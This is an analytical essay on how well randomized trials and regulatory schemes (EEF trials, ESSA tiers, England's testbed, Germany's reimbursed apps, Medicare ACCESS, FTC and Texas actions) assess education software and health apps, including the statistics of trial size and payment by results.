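*Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) covers 82 Education Endowment Foundation trials with about 790,000 pupils. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations and the median was 0.01, so about half of the programs did little or no better than the alternative. Giving more weight to the more precise trials lowered the average to 0.03.

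They also classified 40% of the trials as uninformative, meaning the result was about as compatible with a program that works as with one that doesn't. Another 40% gave evidence of no effect, and 20% gave evidence of a benefit.

The analysis compared how likely each trial's result would be if the program had no effect and if it had a plausible one, assuming that plausible effects are mostly small and rarely above 0.4 SD. It classified a trial as uninformative if neither explanation made the result at least three times as likely as the other did.

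In *Whose Prior is it Anyway?*, Simpson objected that this label depends on the assumed effects. Suppose a trial finds an effect of exactly zero, with a margin of error of 0.15 SD either way. Under Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's assumption, that result is 2.8 times as likely if the program does nothing as if it works, so the trial is just short of informative. If we expect effects twice as large, the ratio rises to 5.3 and the same trial counts as evidence that the program doesn't work.

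Their reply, *The value of consensus priors*, explains that they based the assumption on a review in which randomized studies had an average effect of 0.16 SD. Large trials with independent tests usually find smaller effects, and the EEF average was 0.06, so their choice seems reasonable and, if anything, generous.

Nevill, then EEF's head of evaluation, replied that the trials also show what a program costs and how well schools carry it out. EEF usually compares a program with whatever schools already do, so a null result can mean that both work equally well and the school can choose the cheaper one. She also argued that it would take more than 800 schools to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, and that spending so much on one trial would leave many products untested. (The formula above gives about 850 schools under her assumptions, if each school tests 25 pupils.)

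These are good reasons not to make every trial enormous. But Nevill goes too far in concluding that all EEF trials are informative under a more helpful definition. A school can't learn whether a program raises scores from a trial whose results are consistent with either answer.

Sims (2020), in *Informing Better Trial Design*, argued that much larger trials are affordable and that others had dismissed them because of a miscalculation. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2020), in *On the practicality of extremely large educational RCTs*, doubted this. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, looked at 119 Education Endowment Foundation trials published up to 2025 and found that their precision had not appreciably improved.

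One suggestion is to use narrower tests that match what a program teaches. The median effect is 0.17 SD on narrow tests and 0.10 SD on broad ones, so a trial with a narrow test needs only about a third as many pupils. School districts could use a narrow test as long as an outside publisher writes it.

Sims and colleagues also recommend comparing schools that have adopted a widely used program with similar schools that haven't, using existing exam records. Researchers have tested this method against randomized trials of the same programs. The typical bias was 0.03 SD in one set of comparisons and 0.01 SD in another. Both are small compared with the margin of error in most trials, but 0.03 SD is half the average EEF effect. These results apply only when whole schools choose the program. It is much harder to correct for differences between pupils who choose to practice and pupils who don't,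 so the results don't support the figures that companies publish for their keenest users.

Even if a single trial is imprecise, the average of many trials is useful. Suppose the true effects of programs have an average of 0.06 SD and a standard deviation of 0.06, and a new trial reports 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08. The best estimate then combines the two:

0.06 + 0.06² / (0.06² + 0.08²) × (0.20 − 0.06) ≈ 0.11 SD

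A district that budgeted for 0.20 would probably be disappointed.

### When the software changes during the trial

Pupils in the Maths-Whizz trial used the program in the 2024–25 school year, and the results appeared in June 2026. A school that buys it now gets software at least a year newer than the version tested.

A company can freeze its software for the length of the trial so that the result clearly applies to one version, but it may no longer sell that version by the time the result appears. Freezing can also be impossible if the company rents its language model and the supplier withdraws it. At a minimum, the company should give the evaluator a dated log of every change. An extra outside test midyear would then help show whether the effect grew or shrank after a major update.

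Companies can also use a holdout group, a random set of users who don't get new features for months or years. Suppose a company releases 12 updates in a year, and each appears to raise scores by 0.01 SD in short tests. The total gain should be 0.12 SD. If users with all 12 updates score only 0.04 SD higher than the holdout group, most of the reported gains were due to chance, faded quickly or overlapped.

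A holdout group that keeps last year's tutor measures only the value of the updates. To measure the value of the whole product, some pupils have to go without it. If a very large number of other pupils take the same state exam, about 2,200 pupils individually assigned to go without the tutor are enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. A permanent holdout is hard to justify once the evidence shows that the product helps, so drawing a new group each year is fairer. Users in any holdout should still get security and safety fixes.

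A third approach is to run a small trial every term. With 500 individually assigned pupils per group, one trial has a standard error of about 0.06 SD, which is too large to detect a typical effect. Averaging six such trials reduces the standard error to about 0.026 SD. The average covers successive versions of the software, so it may be a better guide to next year's version than a precise result for an old one. But the average is trustworthy only if it includes all six trials, so before the first one begins, the districts should commit to publishing them all.

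Shared research platforms make small trials cheaper. ASSISTments, a free American mathematics program, has let outside researchers run randomized experiments in its software and analyze anonymized data, so they don't have to recruit schools or build a tutor for each study. But these experiments often measure success by students' later answers in the same program, so a trial of the program's overall value still needs an outside test.

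### What changes for health apps

Health app users rarely share a classroom, so researchers can usually assign them individually. A trial then needs only 392 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2 SD, before allowing for dropout.

Dropout is a bigger problem in app trials than in schools, because nobody makes people finish. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking participants, before the lottery, for permission to obtain their prescriptions, test results and hospital visits from health services or insurers. If someone deletes the app and ignores every questionnaire, researchers can still use those records to see what happened to them. The records can also provide a follow-up after several years at little extra cost, as insurance records did in the ACTIVE trial of brain training.

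Medical records can also be incomplete or misleading. Depression that lifts without treatment may never be recorded. An app that persuades people to see a doctor could increase recorded diagnoses and prescriptions while making people healthier. Hospital admissions are less ambiguous, but they are rare. A trial needs about 10,800 people in each group to detect a fall in admissions from 2% to 1.5% of users.

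A blinded assessor can score depression and anxiety. This clinician interviews each participant with standard questions but doesn't know who had the app, so hopes for the product can't influence the score. Participants have to avoid mentioning the app, and researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking assessors to guess each person's group. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

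Participants still know what they received, so the trial also needs an active control, like Limbic's workbook. For diabetes or blood pressure, the researchers should take the measurements themselves or use an outside laboratory, instead of relying on readings that users type into the app.

A trial with seriously ill people also needs an independent committee that can see the results early and stop the trial if people are getting worse. The committee should agree on its stopping rules in advance, and the company shouldn't see the results until the trial ends. Otherwise the company could press to stop the trial when its product happened to be ahead.

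### How researchers get data from platforms

A district can refuse to buy a tutor unless the company accepts a trial. Researchers who study Instagram or TikTok have no such leverage, and the company holds most of the data. Browser extensions let them change some feeds without permission, but only on computers. They have three other main ways to get data:

| Route | Covers people who wouldn't volunteer? | Lets researchers change the ranking? | Who can refuse? |
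|---|---|---|---|
| Company permission | Yes | Yes, if the company agrees | The company |
| Data donation | No | No | Each user |
| Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act | Yes | No | A regulator, after the company has had a chance to object |

Researchers can run experiments in phone apps with the company's permission, but the company can change the product during the study, as Meta did in 2020.

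In data donation, users download their own records and give them to researchers. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, so a company can't simply refuse. The study of 766 people's ChatGPT histories used this method.

People who donate their data may differ from other users, and those with embarrassing histories are probably less likely to take part. The files may also list what someone watched or clicked but not the posts they scrolled past, which makes it hard to tell what the algorithm offered them.

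Researchers can combine data donation with an experiment. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. A team could recruit volunteers in the EU, pay a random half of them to use that feed for two months, and compare the two groups' sleep and mood. This would work on phones and wouldn't need the company's permission. The donated records could show how many people switched. However, the company designs the alternative feed and could make it unpleasant to use.

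Article 40 of the same law gives researchers a right to some data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must be about "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's physical or mental wellbeing, or about the measures that platforms take against them. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

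Researchers apply for the data through the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, often Ireland. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator then decides whether to change the request. Researchers can ask for the results of a company's A/B tests, so they could look for tests in which engagement rose while users' survey answers got worse. But they can't make a company run a new test or ask its users a new question.

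Researchers could apply for non-public data through this route only from October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Regulators have 80 working days to decide on an application, so even one filed on the first day could have waited until late February 2026. A study that then needed a year of new data couldn't have finished by the end of 2026.

A separate part of Article 40 covers public data, such as posts and view counts. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard for researchers to obtain. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access, and X challenged the fine in court in February 2026.

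Most tutoring programs and health apps have far fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so Article 40 doesn't apply to them. Their customers have to secure access to data in the contract before they buy.

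## What evidence do buyers and regulators require?

Most buyers and regulators accept evidence that the builder produced or paid for. Germany is fairly strict and requires a comparative study before a health app gets a permanent place on the list of apps that insurers pay for. The rules are much looser for American schools, which can spend some federal money on software whose maker has only planned a study.

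| Scheme | What the company must show | Who measures it | Who holds the data | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US evidence tiers for schools | Anything from a randomized trial to a plan for a study | Often a researcher the company hires | Schools hold test scores, the company holds usage records | The company can leave it unpublished |
| England's EdTech Evidence Board | A sound case for the product, including its impact | The company, whose evidence reviewers then assess | The company | No recognition from the board |
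| England's EdTech testbed | Promise in a quick evaluation, then an effect in a trial | Outside evaluators | Normally the evaluators | Schools can still buy the product |
| Germany's reimbursed health apps | A benefit over a comparison group | Researchers the company pays | The company, which submits results to a regulator | The app loses its place on the list |
| Medicare's ACCESS payments | Patients who reach health targets | The organization that treats them | That organization and Medicare | Medicare pays less |
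| US advertising law | Evidence for each claim before making it | The company | The company, unless a regulator demands it | An order to stop, sometimes with a payment |

### Evidence tiers in American schools

The Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), a federal law from 2015, sorts evidence into four tiers. Tier I requires a randomized trial, and Tier II requires a comparison with similar pupils who didn't use the program. Tier III accepts a correlation between use and results, as long as the researchers adjust for differences such as earlier test scores. One well-designed study with a statistically significant benefit can be enough for any of these three tiers. Tier IV requires no results, only a good reason to expect the product to work and a study that is planned or in progress. Some federal grants for struggling schools require evidence from the top three tiers, but many federal programs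 accept Tier IV.

GovTech's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* describes an analysis of 150 common classroom tools. Among those built for education, 2% reached Tier I, 5% Tier II, 14% Tier III and 19% Tier IV, while the other 60% had no qualifying evidence. Two thirds of the 21% with a positive result (Tiers I to III) therefore relied on a correlation. Instructure, which helped run the analysis, also carries out ESSA studies for software companies.

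One of those studies covers DreamBox, a mathematics program for pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade. Its owner, Discovery Education, hired Instructure to do the research. Shah and Scanlan (2025), in *DreamBox Math ESSA Level III Study (2023–24)*, compared heavier with lighter users among 8,393 pupils in one Californian district. This table gives their average percentile on MAP Growth, an outside test, after adjusting for earlier scores and background:

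| DreamBox lessons per week | Kindergarten to grade 2 | Grades 3 to 5 | Grades 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 48 | 43 | 44 |
| Between 2 and 5 | 53 | 47 | 45 |
| More than 5 | 58 | 50 | 46 |

The test is independent, and adjusting for earlier scores removes some of the advantage that stronger pupils start with. But every pupil in the study used DreamBox, so the study had no comparison group, and the heaviest users may just have been more motivated. Only about 10% of the pupils did that many, although Discovery Education recommends five.

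In grades 6 to 8, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On the state exam, the heaviest users in grades 6 and 7 scored the same as the lightest. Shah and Scanlan still concluded that the study satisfies Tier III, because the younger pupils' results were positive. A middle school that checked only the tier could therefore buy DreamBox based on results from much younger children.

Large samples also make it easy to pass a test of statistical significance. With 3,000 pupils, and ignoring the fact that they share schools, a correlation is significant if it is larger than

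1.96 / √3,000 ≈ 0.036

Use could then account for as little as 0.1% of the variation in scores. A buyer should therefore look at the size of the difference as well as the tier, and remember that developer-funded studies tend to find larger effects.

### England's evidence board and testbed

English schools can buy learning software without any evidence that it works. To help them choose, the Department for Education funded a pilot of an EdTech Evidence Board. The Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body for teachers, ran the pilot from April 2025 to March 2026. Trained reviewers judged portfolios that companies submitted.

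The Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria* (2026) sets six prerequisites, such as data protection and accessibility, and six core criteria. The core criteria cover how the company uses evidence, whether schools need the product, how well it is designed, what users experience, whether it can improve teaching or learning, and its impact. Usage data can count toward the user experience criterion. The impact criterion accepts better exam results, higher engagement or a lighter workload for teachers, and it doesn't explicitly require a control group or an outside test. It also covers whether the company has looked for harmful effects.

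Even by these flexible standards, the evidence was poor. *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the pilot found many companies making claims about their products, and that most of these claims were "impossible to substantiate". The products may still work. Evidence in the rest of the market could well be worse, because companies with little evidence had little reason to take part.

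Outsiders cannot check a claim made by Explore Learning, a tuition company. According to IT Brief UK, the company said early pilot data suggested that 90 minutes a week on its platform results in 22 months of progress in one year, but it gave no details of the study's design or sample size. If a pupil normally makes 12 months of progress in a year, the claimed gain is 10 months, compared with the one month found in the independent trial of Maths-Whizz.

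The government's proposed certification scheme for ed tech would focus on whether products meet safety requirements. Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, reported in October that the department would consult on certifying products, after the pilot found that schools struggle to tell which ones meet their needs. A month later, Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reported that the government would run the scheme itself and might make it compulsory if few companies join. A certified tutor might protect pupils' data and filter harmful content without teaching them anything, and schools could easily mistake the certificate for evidence that the tutor works.

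The testbed, launched in May 2026, is more likely to produce such evidence. The Education Endowment Foundation's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base* describes up to 100 rapid evaluations in schools and colleges, followed by up to 15 randomized trials or other robust evaluations of the most promising tools. The second stage should also reveal which tools did well in the first only by luck.

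The foundation will spend £7 million on the second stage, or about £470,000 per evaluation if there are 15. That is close to the average cost of its past trials, many of which were too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The market also has more than 1,000 companies, so a testbed of 15 products won't evaluate most of what schools buy.

### Germany's reimbursed health apps

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe health apps approved by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, and the public insurers pay for them. For permanent approval, a company must submit a comparative study showing that its app has a medical benefit or improves how patients manage their condition and treatment. The company pays for the study, but the institute reviews it and can reject it.

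An app without such a study can usually apply for a provisional place for 12 months, which the institute can extend by up to another 12. The company needs promising early data and an evaluation plan written by an independent institution. If the study then fails to show a benefit, the app loses its place, as several have. Insurers pay for the app while it is still unproven, and the company largely sets the price during the first year.

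Germany's Digital Act of 2024 added a duty for companies to report results while patients are using an app, namely how long and how often they use it, how satisfied they are, and how they rate their own health. The institute is to publish these results. Since January 2026, agreements between companies and insurers must also make at least 20% of the price depend on results.

The app logs its own use, and a company can also collect ratings through it. Reports based on this data have no comparison group and can easily miss people who stopped using the app, so they are useful for monitoring but a weak basis for setting a price. If payment depends on how often people open an app, its maker can earn more by sending extra reminders.

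### Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities, began a planned ten-year test of a payment model called ACCESS on July 5, 2026. Medicare pays participating organizations a fixed annual amount per patient to manage chronic conditions using technology, but they receive the full amount only if enough patients reach health targets. The first group had 150 participants, including digital health companies and AI startups, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*.

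*CMS ACCESS Model Update* (Hethcoat, 2026) lists first-year payments of $420 per patient for diabetes, kidney disease and heart disease, and $180 for depression and anxiety. Medicare pays 80% of these amounts and the patient owes the rest. Medicare withholds half of its share until the end of a 12-month care period. An organization earns full payment only if at least half of its patients meet every required target, such as controlled blood pressure or a sufficient improvement in PHQ-9 score.

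The formula for the reduction appears in HFMA's *CMS Innovation Center Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model* (2026):

reduction = 1 − (share of patients who met the targets / 50%)

If 40% of patients meet the targets, this rule reduces the payment by 1 − 40/50 = 20%. The reduction can't exceed 50%.

The organizations collect the results and report them to Medicare. Hethcoat says the data can come from medical records, laboratories, connected devices such as blood pressure monitors, or "validated outputs from digital health interventions". Some of the evidence can come from the app Medicare is paying for. How easily a company could influence the evidence depends on the measure. Organizations in the scheme can't bill Medicare for their own patients' laboratory tests, such as HbA1c, which have to go through a financially unaffiliated company. But for depression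 scores, the organization that earns the payment may choose when and how to ask patients.

Even accurate data may not show that the care helped. Fierce Healthcare mentions a target of lowering blood pressure by 10 mmHg, and in the Medisafe trial, the average drop among people without the app would have met it. The payment formula doesn't subtract the improvement that patients would have made anyway. ACCESS patients usually have to meet other targets too, so organizations can't necessarily earn full payment by doing nothing.

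Patients who leave early could also affect whether an organization gets full payment. Suppose 40 of its 100 patients meet the targets, and 20 of the others quit before the year ends. If the calculation leaves out those 20, the success rate rises from 40% to 40/80 = 50%, and the organization gets full payment. Medicare limits why an organization can remove patients, but patients can leave for any reason after 90 days. Whether this is a loophole depends on Medicare's detailed rules about whom to count.

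Medicare can learn whether the scheme works. Patients must agree that Medicare may randomly assign them to a control group, and its own billing records can show whether those patients needed more hospital care. Sutton and Shiff (2025), in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, also promise a public directory of each organization's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. The earliest 12-month care periods end in July 2027, so no full-year results exist yet.

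### Advertising claims and the Pieces settlement

American advertising law applies even to products that no public scheme evaluates. The Federal Trade Commission requires a company to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it. For health claims, that basis must be sound scientific evidence, usually from randomized trials. Nobody checks the evidence in advance, and the commission normally asks for it only if it investigates, as it did with Lumosity.

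The same rule applies to claims about an AI system's accuracy. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, but the commission said in 2025 that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general writing. The commission's order required the company to stop making such claims without evidence and to notify its customers, but didn't include a fine.

States have similar laws. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that the AI makes up. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had represented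 its error rate accurately.

The claim would be very hard to verify. Suppose doctors check n summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need

n ≈ 3 / p = 300,000 summaries

Reviewing 300,000 summaries at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time doctor. If software chose which summaries the doctors saw, the result would also depend on how many errors the software missed. A company can also report fewer severe errors by defining "severe" more narrowly.

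Under the settlement, Pieces paid no penalty. If it advertises such a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. Publishing the method would let a hospital see how many summaries the company checked and who checked them, but the hospital would need to check some itself to know whether the figure was right.

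These schemes mostly don't cover recommender feeds. Doctors don't prescribe Instagram, schools don't buy it, and Meta rarely makes the kind of specific health claim it would have to substantiate. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data but doesn't require a platform to show that its feed benefits anyone.

### Paying by results

Contracts that pay by results are attractive because they move risk to the company that built the program. If a school pays £50 per pupil up front and the program fails, the school loses the money. When £25 of that depends on results, a failure halves the company's income, so it has a reason to help teachers use the program properly. Companies that expect to fail may not bid.

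A company that supplies the measure of its own system's success may be able to raise the result by changing how it is measured. Suppose a contract pays £1,000 for each percentage point of lessons that end in mastery. In the Rori data, lowering the mastery threshold would have raised that share by nine points, so under such a contract the company could have earned another £9,000 by changing that one setting.

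An outside test doesn't fully solve this, and a company whose income depends on one shouldn't see the questions beforehand. In 1969, the school district in Texarkana hired Dorsett Educational Systems to teach struggling pupils with teaching machines, and paid it according to their gains on standardized tests. The company's lessons turned out to include questions from the tests. A larger US federal experiment, begun in 1970, found that pupils taught by companies under such contracts did little better than pupils in ordinary classes.

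Small contracts also make payment largely a matter of luck. Suppose a district randomly assigns pupils, and pays the bonus if those with the program score at least 0.05 SD higher than those without it:

| Pupils per group | Chance that a useless program earns the bonus | Chance that a program with a true effect of 0.1 SD does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 64% |
| 2,000 | 6% | 94% |

With 100 pupils per group, the company with the useless program would be paid more than a third of the time. Districts could reduce the problem by pooling their results. They could also pay in proportion to the gain, so a tiny difference in scores doesn't decide the whole bonus.

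I think payment by results is worth trying where someone other than the company runs the test, a lottery decides who is in the comparison group, and the calculation includes everyone offered the product. Otherwise, a fixed price is probably better, because it at least gives the company no extra reason to inflate its figures.

### Do strict rules favor large companies?

A randomized trial costs about the same however many customers a company has. British companies that specialize in personalized learning have an average turnover of about £1 million a year, so a typical £500,000 trial would cost an average one half its annual turnover, and most are probably smaller than average. The Chartered College of Teaching's *EdTech Evidence Board Project* records companies' complaints that cost and complexity make it hard to gather evidence, especially for small firms and startups.

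Payment by results can have the same effect. An organization that treats 10,000 people for depression under ACCESS has to wait more than a year for up to $720,000 from Medicare, a delay that a large company can afford more easily than a startup.

Trials also take time. Open Innovation Team's *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed*, a report for the Department for Education, warns that AI products change faster than research cycles. If a useful AI tutor has to wait two years for approval, pupils miss its benefits in the meantime.

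In *The Myth of the Evidence-Based Curriculum*, Polikoff and Scollan-Rowley (2026) argue that two problems contribute more to weak evidence than the curriculum industry does. They say states don't track which materials schools use, so independent researchers lack the data to study them, and the main research standards set unrealistic expectations. They have consulted for curriculum companies and think most of these companies want rigorous evaluation.

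These are serious objections to making every company pay for a large trial before it can sell anything, but they are a much weaker defense of accepting internal metrics. When nobody can tell which products work, schools have to rely on reputation and sales pitches, which also favor large companies.

Public money can pay for trials that small companies can't afford, as it does in England's testbed. Better state records would make comparisons between schools cheaper. Provisional approval reduces the delay, but it needs a deadline. A German app loses that approval if it can't prove its benefit in time, whereas an American program can reach Tier IV with a study that hasn't produced results yet.

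Buyers and regulators should also require more evidence when more is at stake. A teacher who tries a free app with one class for a month risks very little. A state that requires a reading program in every school risks far more, but it also has the pupils, exam results and bargaining power to run a proper trial first.
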